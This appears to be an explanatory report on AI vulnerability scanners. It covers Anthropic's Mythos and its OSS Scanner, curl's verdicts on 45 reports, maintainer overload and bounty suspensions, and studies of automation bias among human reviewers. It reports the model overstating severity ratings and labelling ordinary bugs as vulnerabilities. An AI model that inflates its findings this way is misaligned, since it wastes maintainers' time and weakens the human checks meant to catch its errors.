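Echo also compared Mythos's severity ratings for 27 published CVE records with independent scores and the maintainers' assessments. Of the eight flaws Mythos had rated critical, one kept that rating. The ratings disagreed in 14 cases, and Mythos had overstated the severity in 13 of them.

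In two of the cases, the model, Mythos, rated a flaw critical without accounting for the access an attacker would need or the limits on what the attack could do. Temporal is software that runs long business processes, called workflows, and keeps users apart in separate areas called namespaces. Mythos reported that an attacker could control workflows across namespaces. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw at 2.3 out of 10, which is low, because the attacker would already need a namespace that held a privileged internal credential, and could then affect only workflows they already knew about. For the flaw in the storage software MinIO, an outside firm lowered the rating to high, and MinIO lowered it to medium, because the attack needs a token with root access to the storage cluster and then only allows reading.

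Both corrections depend on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker would start with, and often neither is clear from the source code. The outside firm got only halfway to MinIO's answer. It may have known less than MinIO about typical installations, or Claude's rating may have influenced it, but we can't tell which from one case.

Maintainers aren't neutral judges of severity either, since a low rating makes a flaw less urgent and less embarrassing. So the lower ratings Garrity found from them across the public ledger don't prove that Claude was wrong every time. The Temporal and MinIO decisions are more convincing because the maintainers named conditions that anyone who knows the software can check.

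Underrated flaws are harder to notice than overrated ones. Mythos understated the severity of one of the 27 flaws, in the data-processing tool jq. The outside firms start with findings that look high or critical, so a serious flaw that Claude has rated low may go unreviewed for years. A team that uses AI ratings to order its queue should also review some of the lowest-rated findings.

### The OSS Scanner leaves the checking to maintainers

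Anthropic responded to the queue by offering maintainers the findings unchecked. On 8 October it launched the OSS Scanner, a free service for established open-source projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. Maintainers apply through GitHub. If Anthropic accepts the project, it runs an initial scan, emails a bundle of reports, and scans again from time to time for new flaws and ones it missed. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some propose a fix. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic's announcement, which describes the reports as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage".

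The maintainers must then do all the work the outside firms did, from reproduction to severity rating. In return, they can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates a report. Projects can pause the reports or leave. Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports and have time for more.

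A good argument for this arrangement is that maintainers know their threat model, while outside firms have to guess at it. A maintainer can sometimes dismiss in a minute a finding that an outsider would take a day to reproduce. But the findings no longer get a second opinion before they reach the maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, so nobody else will notice if a maintainer is too tired to disagree with Claude.

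Before the launch, penetration testers (who attack systems, with permission, to find weaknesses) assessed 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, covering 48 projects. According to Anthropic, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Under the dashboard's definition, that would be a true positive rate of 99%, even though 12 of the 97 reports would have been no use to the maintainers. The test also left out low-severity findings, which made up nearly all of curl's first batch.

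Google says in *From finding to fixing* that scanners relying on AI agents alone often produce many false positives. It says that OSS-Fuzz, its service for running fuzzers on open-source projects, which Anthropic took as its model, has almost none. Google has an interest in this comparison, but the difference has a sound technical basis. A fuzzer reports a flaw because it has found an input that makes the program fail, so the maintainer starts with a way to reproduce the failure. An AI scanner may instead start from an argument about the code, which somebody then has to check. AI reports can also come with a working attack. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, told Help Net Security that such a report is "basically job done for an engineer". He rated Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as highly as those from people and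 sometimes higher.

### How curl judged 45 reports

curl's maintainers joined the scheme at the end of October, and the 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived in one email on 5 November, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's system had rated one of the 45 medium and the rest low. Daniel Stenberg filed them as separate public issues over several days.

Early press coverage relied on an incomplete count. On 6 November, curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and left nine undecided. By 18 November they had reached an initial verdict on all 45 reports, according to daniel.haxx.se. They counted only five as vulnerabilities, so they must have changed their minds about at least one of the six. Of the other 40, 36 were just bugs and four described no real problem.

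The batch's score therefore depends on what counts as a correct finding. If the outside firms counted every real bug, it would score about 91%, since 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. That is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. But Anthropic's email described the batch as a list of vulnerabilities, and by that standard it scores 11%. Stenberg thinks the reports are of high quality but that far too many of the problems in them are labelled as vulnerabilities.

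The comparison with other reports supports him. About 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be just bugs, against 80% of this batch. The batch also had a smaller share of confirmed vulnerabilities than the year's average. Some of the difference is due to curl's higher bar for low severity. The project is also an unusually hard target, since people and tools have searched it so often that few easy flaws remain. Its results can't be applied to a project that nobody has audited.

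Checking each report also took longer than necessary. Stenberg complains that the reports were excessively long even when the issue was simple. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the text and write the fix. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had run into them. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open on 18 November.

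*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes an earlier scan, in May, in which Mythos Preview analysed 178,000 lines of curl's code. Of the five vulnerabilities it reported, one was real but of low severity, one was just a bug, and three were false alarms. According to SecurityWeek, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, since other AI tools had already helped to identify 200 to 300 issues in curl, including at least a dozen vulnerabilities. False alarms fell from three in five in May to four in 45 in November. Five is a tiny sample, but the fall suggests that the main difficulty has moved from confirming that a bug exists to judging whether it matters.

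### Testing VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck is Glasswing's most persistent public critic. VulnCheck says that Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by November but only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Over the same period, duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Garrity finds it odd that the true positive rate went up while duplicates and withdrawn findings accumulated.

The count of 217 fixed flaws is too low. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for every finding the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard shows 629 patched. Infosecurity Magazine breaks the ledger down into 4,866 findings reported to maintainers and 217 fixed, plus duplicates, withdrawals and findings not yet reported. The first two numbers add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. So the ledger seems to include nearly every report, but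 to list about 410 patched flaws as only reported. This may be because Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends, though the company doesn't explain the gap.

Garrity's own total of 442 CVE records is further evidence that fixing had not stalled, because maintainers usually publish such a record along with a fix. Between his September and November posts, the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629. Outsiders can't verify all 629, though, and Garrity is right to complain that Anthropic's public lists are inconsistent with each other.

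Dividing fixes by candidates also makes little sense, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. By November, they had patched about 12% of the findings reported to them, up from 6% in May but still low. Anthropic said in May that high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include bugs that already had a patch.

In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. If somebody else had already reported the flaw, Anthropic would label it differently. Garrity reads the duplicates as proof that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's findings wait, but the jump to 1,670 is not evidence of outside competition.

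Anthropic also failed to catch duplicates among its findings before reporting them. It says many of the findings it reported turned out to repeat others, so it stopped counting them. In its October announcement, the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers. By 2 November the dashboard showed 3,225. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of new duplicates, which suggests that roughly a third of the unchecked reports repeated another one. This is an estimate, because Anthropic also withdrew some findings and may have sent new ones in October. If it is about right, Anthropic could have avoided sending maintainers well over a thousand reports by comparing the findings in its own files.

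This also mostly explains the true positive rate. The rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and most of the duplicates seem to have come by the direct route. A duplicate of a real bug would count as a true positive anyway. The 419 withdrawn findings are not all false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry. Anthropic has not published how many it withdrew because they were wrong.

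Garrity has better evidence for his point about delay. In September, he found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes an earlier case in which the security firm AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. In these cases, the search for existing fixes either failed or took place too long before the report went out.

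In another press error about the same data, Infosecurity Magazine describes the 5,276 ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as "validated as real unique vulnerabilities". Most of them went directly to maintainers without outside validation.

### A checking procedure

A team can follow Glasswing's stages but should change the order. Comparing a candidate finding with earlier reports and recent fixes usually takes minutes, while reproducing it can take hours, so the comparisons should come first. The team should check for a fix again on the day it sends the report, because the finding may have waited for months.

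A person may need to reproduce a flaw even when an AI system has found it and written the report. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) notes that a model may refuse to build a working attack, which leaves the finder to do it. A reviewer who can't reproduce a flaw should record it as unproven, since the test may be wrong. Preparing the threat model before a scan saves money as well as time. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans that started from a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, and maintainers received fewer findings outside the threat model.

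Reviewers should rate severity before they see the AI's rating. Otherwise they will start from the AI's rating, and a reviewer who lowers it from critical to high may feel that the job is done.

| Step | What the checker does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove repeats | Compares the candidate with the rest of the batch and with earlier reports, looking at the cause of the flaw and not just the wording | Maintainers close several reports as the same bug |
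| Reproduce the flaw | Triggers it in a clean copy of the current software, by a route that an attacker could use | The flaw appears only in the finder's own set-up, or reviewers confirm findings without running anything |
| Apply the threat model | Writes down what access the attacker needs at the start and what the attack adds to it | Maintainers agree that the bugs are real but reject most of them as vulnerabilities |
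| Rate the severity | Chooses a rating without seeing the AI's, then explains any difference | Reviewers hardly ever change the AI's rating, or maintainers keep lowering the reviewers' |
| Look for an existing fix | Searches the latest code and open reports, and does so again on the day of sending | The fix is older than the report |
| Write the report | Sends a short account with the proof of concept, any tested patch, a list of the checks nobody has done, and the name of someone who can answer questions | Maintainers reply less often, or the patch blocks the demonstration but leaves the cause in place |
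| Compare the verdicts | Records the maintainers' decision beside the reviewer's, and reviews a random sample of the candidates still waiting | The reviewers confirm more findings but maintainers don't accept more, or nobody can estimate the error rate in the queue |

A maintainer who receives unchecked reports has to start at the first step in the table, whatever the sender's true positive rate. If the sender has already done some of the steps, the maintainer can repeat them on a few reports and skip them on the rest as long as the results agree. The maintainer can't skip the threat model step, because only the project can decide what it promises to protect.

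## Controlling the flow of reports to the people who must judge them

The number of flaw reports has grown much faster than the number of people who can check them. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) state that assessing a report to curl takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss a report of an invented flaw as soon as she finds that the function named in it doesn't exist, but she has to follow a detailed and mostly correct argument to the end before she can say whether an attacker would gain anything.

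According to OpenSSL in Infosecurity Magazine, incorrect reports take about as much expert attention as correct ones, and sometimes more, because showing that a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than showing that it can.

Producing reports is very cheap by comparison. Stenberg quotes an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours, which the firm prices at $128,000, not including any fixes.

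### What OpenSSL's reports cost in hours

In 2025, OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month. It now receives up to 70. Over the past twelve months it received just over 400 vulnerability reports, and 43 of them led to a CVE record.

OpenSSL hasn't published how long its reviews take, so these estimates use the two to eight hours per report that Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gave in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. At that rate, 400 reports take 800 to 3,200 hours, or half a year to two years of work for one person (at 1,600 hours a year). That is 19 to 74 hours of checking for each CVE record. A month with nine reports takes 18 to 72 hours, and a month with 70 takes 140 to 560, which is full-time work for about one to four people. Robinson's range is a rough figure from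 an interview, and Stenberg's "hours to days" suggests that the upper end may be too low.

Suppose a project has two people who can spend a total of 270 hours a month judging reports. If they receive nine reports in a month, they can spend 30 hours on each, but if they receive 70, they have less than four hours for each. Nobody has decided to stop judging the reports, but a report that needs a full day can now get it only if others get less time.

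Delays build up well before a reviewer's time is full. In the simplest queueing model, reports arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in turn. If reports fill a share ρ of the reviewer's time, the average wait before a review starts is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review. If a review takes one working day on average, the average wait is four working days when the reviewer is 80% busy and 19 when she is 95% busy. A reviewer that far behind will be tempted to skim reports, ignore them or accept whatever the AI concluded.

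### How curl's reports changed

In May 2025, Stenberg began asking everyone who reported a flaw in curl whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent AI-generated nonsense. He wrote in his announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *4 posts tagged “daniel-stenberg”*, that curl had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. According to Axios, Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. One report in his slides names a function that doesn't exist and includes an invented record of a crash.

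On 1 February 2026 curl ended its bug bounty and left HackerOne, the platform through which it had received reports. GitHub worked poorly as a replacement, so curl returned to HackerOne in March without restoring the bounty. After that, false reports almost disappeared, but reports came in at about double the 2025 rate. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, slightly higher than in 2024. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, though he had asked on social media, where people who agree are more likely to reply.

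Ending payment may have helped, but Stenberg mainly credits better tools. He told Elektroniktidningen that HackerOne had done basically nothing new that could explain the change, and that many projects elsewhere had seen it too. The timing means the two causes can't be separated at curl, but curl's experience shows that ending payment doesn't necessarily reduce the load.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost all his days on the queue. For each real flaw he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug had appeared and write a public advisory, while keeping the reporter and the rest of the team informed. For the first time, his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. He admitted that the team could ignore the reports,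 but said its members felt responsible for software that runs on nearly every device.

The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Under the terms in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), customers with paid support contracts kept full service and the public bug tracker stayed open. Curl issues its own CVE records, and CVE rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg accepted the risk that someone else would have to issue a record in an emergency, but nobody needed one. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers had rested and got back to reviewing new features and improving documentation.

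The flood of saved-up reports he expected in August didn't come. The first report arrived within 30 minutes of reopening, and seven arrived that week, one of which was confirmed as a low-severity flaw, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. That is roughly the rate of late May, so a month's worth of reports had not piled up. Some people may have sent their findings elsewhere or lost interest, and some flaws may have gone unreported.

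The pause could have delayed a serious report. In October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of a flaw rated high severity, its first since 2023. Stenberg announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) that the release would also fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities. The report of the serious flaw seems to have arrived after early September, when curl was still planning to release at the end of October. If the finder had tried to send it in the first days of July, it would have waited a month.

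### Requiring a working proof of concept

In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker would gain. GitHub's *Raising the bar* says the company will treat a report as incomplete if it claims that something "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. Researchers may use any tool, including AI, but they must check its output before sending it. If they report a type of finding that GitHub has already excluded, their reputation score on HackerOne may fall.

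This moves much of the checking to the sender and lets the recipient start by running something. Google made a similar change for Chrome and Android. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) quotes Google as now preferring concise reports that contain only a way to reproduce the flaw and the files needed to check it. This also addresses a common complaint that AI reports are too long.

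A proof of concept still doesn't show whether a bug breaks a security rule. GitHub receives many accurate reports of attacks that require the victim to download a malicious project, but it considers downloading the project the user's own decision to trust that code. Most of the 45 Anthropic findings at curl were likewise real bugs but not vulnerabilities.

The requirement can also exclude real flaws that are hard to trigger. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* dismisses this problem by stating that an issue nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so is not a security bug. That rule is understandable as a way to manage a queue, but the claim is wrong because a better attacker may be able to trigger a flaw that the reporter could not.

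AI tools can often write proofs of concept too, so requiring one will probably filter out fewer reports as the tools improve. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google's programme for its open-source software asked for stronger proof in March. Seven months later, Google stopped accepting most reports to that programme anyway.

### Asking for a patch and working in public

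In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes his advice that people who find flaws read the documentation and also send a patch. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, wrote rules to that effect, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

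Every report must give the exact version affected, a description, a way to reproduce the problem and the conditions under which it occurs. Anyone who used AI should also have the tool read the kernel's threat model, propose a fix and test it. Developers may ignore reports that don't follow this guidance. They say a tested fix saves them a lot of time even if it is wrong, because it helps them understand the bug.

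But a bad patch also takes time to review, and it may look convincing. In August, 1Password's Off-by-1 Labs found that 49.3% of the AI-written fixes it tested left at least one existing route of attack open, and another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). The AI did much better when it had proper background information. Maintainers should therefore treat a reporter's patch as an explanation of the bug until someone who knows the code has reviewed it.

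The kernel developers also require people to treat any bug they found with AI as public. In their experience, several researchers report such a bug at about the same time, often on the same day. A public report shows later finders that the bug has already been reported, and it lets more developers help with the fix. The reporter mentions that a proof of concept exists but keeps it private. But attackers can read the public report too.

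### When secrecy still helps

Tarreau, who also maintains the traffic-management software HAProxy, told Elektroniktidningen that the secrecy periods of coordinated disclosure are "pointless" for flaws that widely available tools can find. HAProxy has received reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and anyone could publish it the next day.

Secrecy helps less when other people find the flaw more often. If independent finders turn up at random, on average once every 30 days, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw during a 90-day secrecy period is about 5% (e to the power of −3). For a seven-day period it is about 79%. Most of those finders will be honest, so the flaw may stay out of attackers' hands for longer than this suggests. A project can roughly estimate its own rate from the dates of duplicate reports, but the estimate will leave out attackers, who don't report what they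 find.

AI also makes publication more dangerous. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). If he is right, the kernel's practice of withholding the proof of concept gives limited protection, because an attacker's agent can write its own. He proposes patching and releasing fixes faster, which would help whether an attacker found the flaw independently or read about it.

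The best policy is therefore to publish early when a fix is close or the harm is small, and to keep a serious flaw private while the maintainers work on it. For flaws that aren't already public, the kernel developers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The curl project said it would publish no details of October's serious flaw before the release, though it would give Linux distributors and paying customers advance notice.

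### Ending or suspending payment

Google's open-source reward programme covers software such as the Go programming language and has paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google now says on its rules page that "as of October 1, 2026, we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). It blamed a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which were invalid.

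The suspension is only partial. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, such as the settings of its code repositories, and will process older reports. It may accept reports of some other flaws through its cloud programme, and it pays for security improvements through a separate patch programme. Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes a suspension until that year.

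The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for several open-source projects, paused its payouts earlier in 2026. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, lost its reward money as a result but kept accepting reports, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Intel also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 but didn't confirm that AI reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026).

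Ending payment removes a reason to send hundreds of guesses in the hope that one earns money. Google was paying for reports in October and still receiving mostly invalid ones, while curl was receiving mostly real bugs without paying. This fits the explanation, but the two differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. Ending payment also takes income from people who do careful work and closes off one way for newcomers to learn. A programme can instead stop paying only for minor findings. GitHub now sends branded merchandise to people whose reports lead to a small improvement but show no significant risk.

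### Agreed pauses

The OpenJS Foundation hosts JavaScript projects, and its security team issues CVE records for many of them. Following curl's example, the team paused all security operations from 17 September to 6 October and invited other projects to join. Unlike curl, it kept watching for emergencies. None came, and reports ran slightly below their usual volume, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The team issued no CVE records during the pause, yet it published 34 in September, its highest monthly total.

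Announcing a pause together makes it easier for volunteers to rest without feeling they have abandoned their users, but it doesn't add reviewing capacity. Both teams were also lucky in their timing. Two weeks after the OpenJS break ended, Node.js, which belongs to the same foundation but issues its own CVE records, had to fix a flaw that let attackers run their own code. A project that pauses should therefore keep one person on call for emergencies and have a rule for what counts as an emergency.

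### Putting AI ahead of the human reviewers

TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026) reports that Jamie Thomas of IBM, speaking at an open-source conference, proposed using AI to filter out duplicate and bogus reports, assess severity and pick out urgent cases. HackerOne also recommends AI triage, combined with human oversight. AI triage could save more time than any other measure here, but the people overseeing it may never see its errors.

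When a system filters reports, maintainers no longer see the rejected ones unless someone deliberately reads them. If the system merges duplicates, they may miss that the second report describes a different route to the same code, or a worse result. If it writes summaries, they lose the small signs that a reporter was guessing. They also miss patterns in bad reports. Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that several reports to curl that month turned out to come from unclear documentation. A filter would have been right to reject them as vulnerabilities, but the maintainers might never have learned that the documentation was misleading people.

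The decisions can also be close. A week later, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then withdrew it after deciding it was just a bug, according to his *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. A filter has to make such decisions from the report and the code alone, and reporters can use a similar model to polish their drafts until they pass the filter.

If a filter rejected 80% of the roughly 360 OpenSSL reports that led to no CVE record, people would have about 290 fewer reports to check, saving 580 to 2,320 hours at two to eight hours each. If it also wrongly rejected 5% of the 43 reports that did lead to a CVE record, they would miss about two real vulnerabilities a year. Reading a random tenth of the rejected reports would give them only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of them.

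A small project can't measure such a filter well, so it should use AI only to group reports and find possible duplicates, and let people close them. At the Node.js developers' summit in October, Rafael Gonzaga proposed a lasting case history so that reviewers don't have to rebuild the context for every report. People would still make every decision. A company with thousands of reports can let a system close some of them, because it has enough rejections to estimate the error rate. Even then, people should read every rejected report that claims serious harm.

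### Skilled researchers in the same queue

Shubham Shah, a security researcher who co-founded the firm Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports and act on them. Prompt replies help keep good researchers interested. He said he can't see himself continuing to send original research to certain programmes, including some he has contributed to for a decade, if they can't tell him from a reporter with no credibility. One researcher's account doesn't show how many others feel the same. But if people like him leave first, the average report gets worse and programmes have even more reason to distrust their reporters.

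GitHub responded by separating the queues. For reports made from 27 July 2026, an invitation-only group receives faster replies and higher payments. A high-severity flaw pays $20,000 in this group, compared with $5,000 in the public programme. GitHub's *Next chapter* sets the requirement for joining the group at one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Public reporters without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they build one.

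This rewards accuracy over volume and gives people like Shah a reason to stay. It also makes a newcomer's first few reports matter a great deal. Someone with a good record can still send unchecked AI output, so reviewers should use a reporter's record to decide what to read first, but judge each flaw on its evidence.

### What to do first

A small project should begin by publishing its threat model and the kernel's four requirements for a report. It should close any report that doesn't meet those requirements after one standard reply, but still take a quick look at reports of serious harm even if the proof is incomplete. It can then make minor reports public so that later finders can see them. If it pays for reports, it should next stop paying for minor ones, and stop paying altogether only if most reports are still worthless. It should also limit the hours its people spend on reports each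 week, and announce a pause before they are exhausted. Removing old code that nobody needs will also reduce the number of reports. Linux dropped support for some older network drivers after a flood of false AI reports about them.

A large company has paid staff who can take turns resting, so it has less excuse to stop accepting reports. It should first give researchers with good records a faster queue and reserve some review time for newcomers. Next, it should require proof and pay more for serious findings. It can then use AI to sort the reports, but should let the AI reject them only after people have measured its mistakes. If the company still has to suspend a programme, it should suspend only the failing part and keep accepting reports of serious flaws.

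| Number to watch | Small project | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that new reports need, as a share of reviewers' hours | Above 80%, tighten the rules or plan a pause | Above 80% in any product team, move or hire reviewers |
| Age of the oldest unread report | If it keeps rising for a month, stop taking minor reports privately | If it keeps rising, check whether low-ranked reports ever reach a person |
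| Share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities | If it falls, ask for better proof or clarify the threat model | The same, counted separately for new and proven reporters |
| Days until someone else reports the same flaw | If shorter than the time to a fix, fix faster or work in public | If shorter than the secrecy period, shorten the period |
| Wrong rejections | Count reports that the project closed and later reopened | Measure the AI's error rate on rejected reports, by claimed severity |
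| Time until a person replies | Compare it with what the project promises reporters | Track it for proven researchers, and ask those who leave why |

If the share of reports that are confirmed holds steady while the hours spent judging reports keep rising, stricter rules won't solve the problem, because the extra reports are as good as the old ones. The team then needs more people who can judge reports, and money to pay them.

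## Testing whether reviewers still judge for themselves

Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. If their verdicts were right, someone who approved the same findings without opening them would also have been right 94.2% of the time, and the signatures would look the same. A manager would struggle to notice such a reviewer from ordinary work. The manager would have to recheck about 50 of the reviewer's approvals to have a 95% chance of including at least one false finding, and would then have to recognise it, because the chance that 50 such findings are all real is about 5% (0.942 to the power of 50).

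Records of review activity don't establish whether reviewers still judge for themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code changes in open-source AI projects. About 80% of changes with no detected AI use had a formal human review in both early 2024 and mid-2026, but reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per line of code in mid-2026. They may have been paying less attention, or they may have been spreading a similar effort over more code, since the typical regular contributor's output had nearly tripled.

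Surveys don't settle whether reviewers still judge for themselves either. Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2025), in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries and found that they rely on human oversight before using AI output, but a survey can't measure how many errors that oversight stops.

### Two kinds of error and two ways to count them

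Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer confirms a false finding or an inflated severity. In an error of omission, they miss what the machine didn't flag, as when a reviewer overlooks a serious flaw next to the minor one the AI reported.

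Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for something unusual over long periods become less likely to notice it, so rare errors are especially easy to miss. As an AI finder improves, its remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for people to catch.

Tests of reviewers should measure over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses this measure. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) instead measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reviewer who approves everything has a false trust rate of only 5.8%, but her over-reliance is 100%. Measuring over-reliance requires a supply of wrong answers.

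### What experiments with reviewers have found

The closest experiments are in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots of reported vulnerabilities and judged whether each was real. Each participant judged five with explanations from the language model GPT-4 and five with messages from Qodana, an ordinary code scanner. The ten who began with the AI explanations were right 52% of the time with them and 56% with Qodana. The ten who began with Qodana were right 24% of the time with it and 30% with the AI explanations. Neither difference between the tools was statistically significant, but 13 of the 20 participants preferred the AI explanations.

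Johnson and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to the order of the tools, but with ten people in each group, it could also reflect who happened to be in them. The experiment is too small to give an error rate for professional reviewers, but it shows that people can like an explanation that doesn't measurably help them decide. Some of the explanations also described false alarms as real vulnerabilities. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same fault in the plugin developed from this prototype.

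In a later experiment, 24 people used that plugin and a redesigned version, which had to consult the code and the scanner's rule before explaining anything. The redesign raised the odds of a correct fix by a factor of 2.6 but made no detectable difference to triage accuracy. The researchers call the triage result uninformative, so it doesn't show that the two versions are equal. Both versions supplied AI explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people judge better without them.

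Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, came closer to a test with planted cases. They hid 48 quality problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some reviewers worked alone, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and some started from a review that they believed an AI had written and that listed every planted problem.

Reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. That alone doesn't prove bias, since many of those issues were valid. The better evidence is that they added little to what ChatGPT had found. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the reviewers who started from them ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who had worked alone. They mostly looked where the AI had flagged issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*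 (2026) calls the AI's help counterproductive, which overstates these results, because reviewers found as many planted problems with it as without it. The model is old and few of the problems concerned security, so the percentages don't carry over to an AI finder in 2026, though the narrowing of attention probably does.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people on real projects who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents between January and July 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. Approval of human-written code showed no such trend, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the AI's code may have improved, and the study didn't measure how many defects got through. The reviewers' comments stayed just as varied and specific, so a manager checking for lazier comments would not have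 noticed a change.

Telling reviewers that AI did the work may not make them check it much more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer where it was complex, but their eye movements didn't show a more thorough inspection. The researchers didn't measure whether the practitioners found more faults in labelled code.

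Experiments outside software give mixed results on how AI explanations affect people's judgement. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people accepted more of an AI's answers as correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation, even though they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. In *From Text to Trust*, AI-written analysis didn't significantly change over-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain the difference. That research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If that holds for vulnerability reports, a proof of concept the reviewer can run should protect her judgement better than a long argument.

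None of these experiments tested professional security reviewers on an AI finder's reports. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor company networks for attacks, found that they worried more about relying too much on AI than about AI inventing answers. It leaves a controlled experiment on their triage to future work.

Airports already run a similar test on baggage screeners. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener stops it. Supervisors collect results quickly because a screener sees many bags in a shift and decides on each in seconds. A vulnerability report can take a day to review, and competent people may disagree about the answer. The same method can be used to test vulnerability reviewers, but screeners' scores can't be used to estimate how well those reviewers would do.

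### Planting false findings

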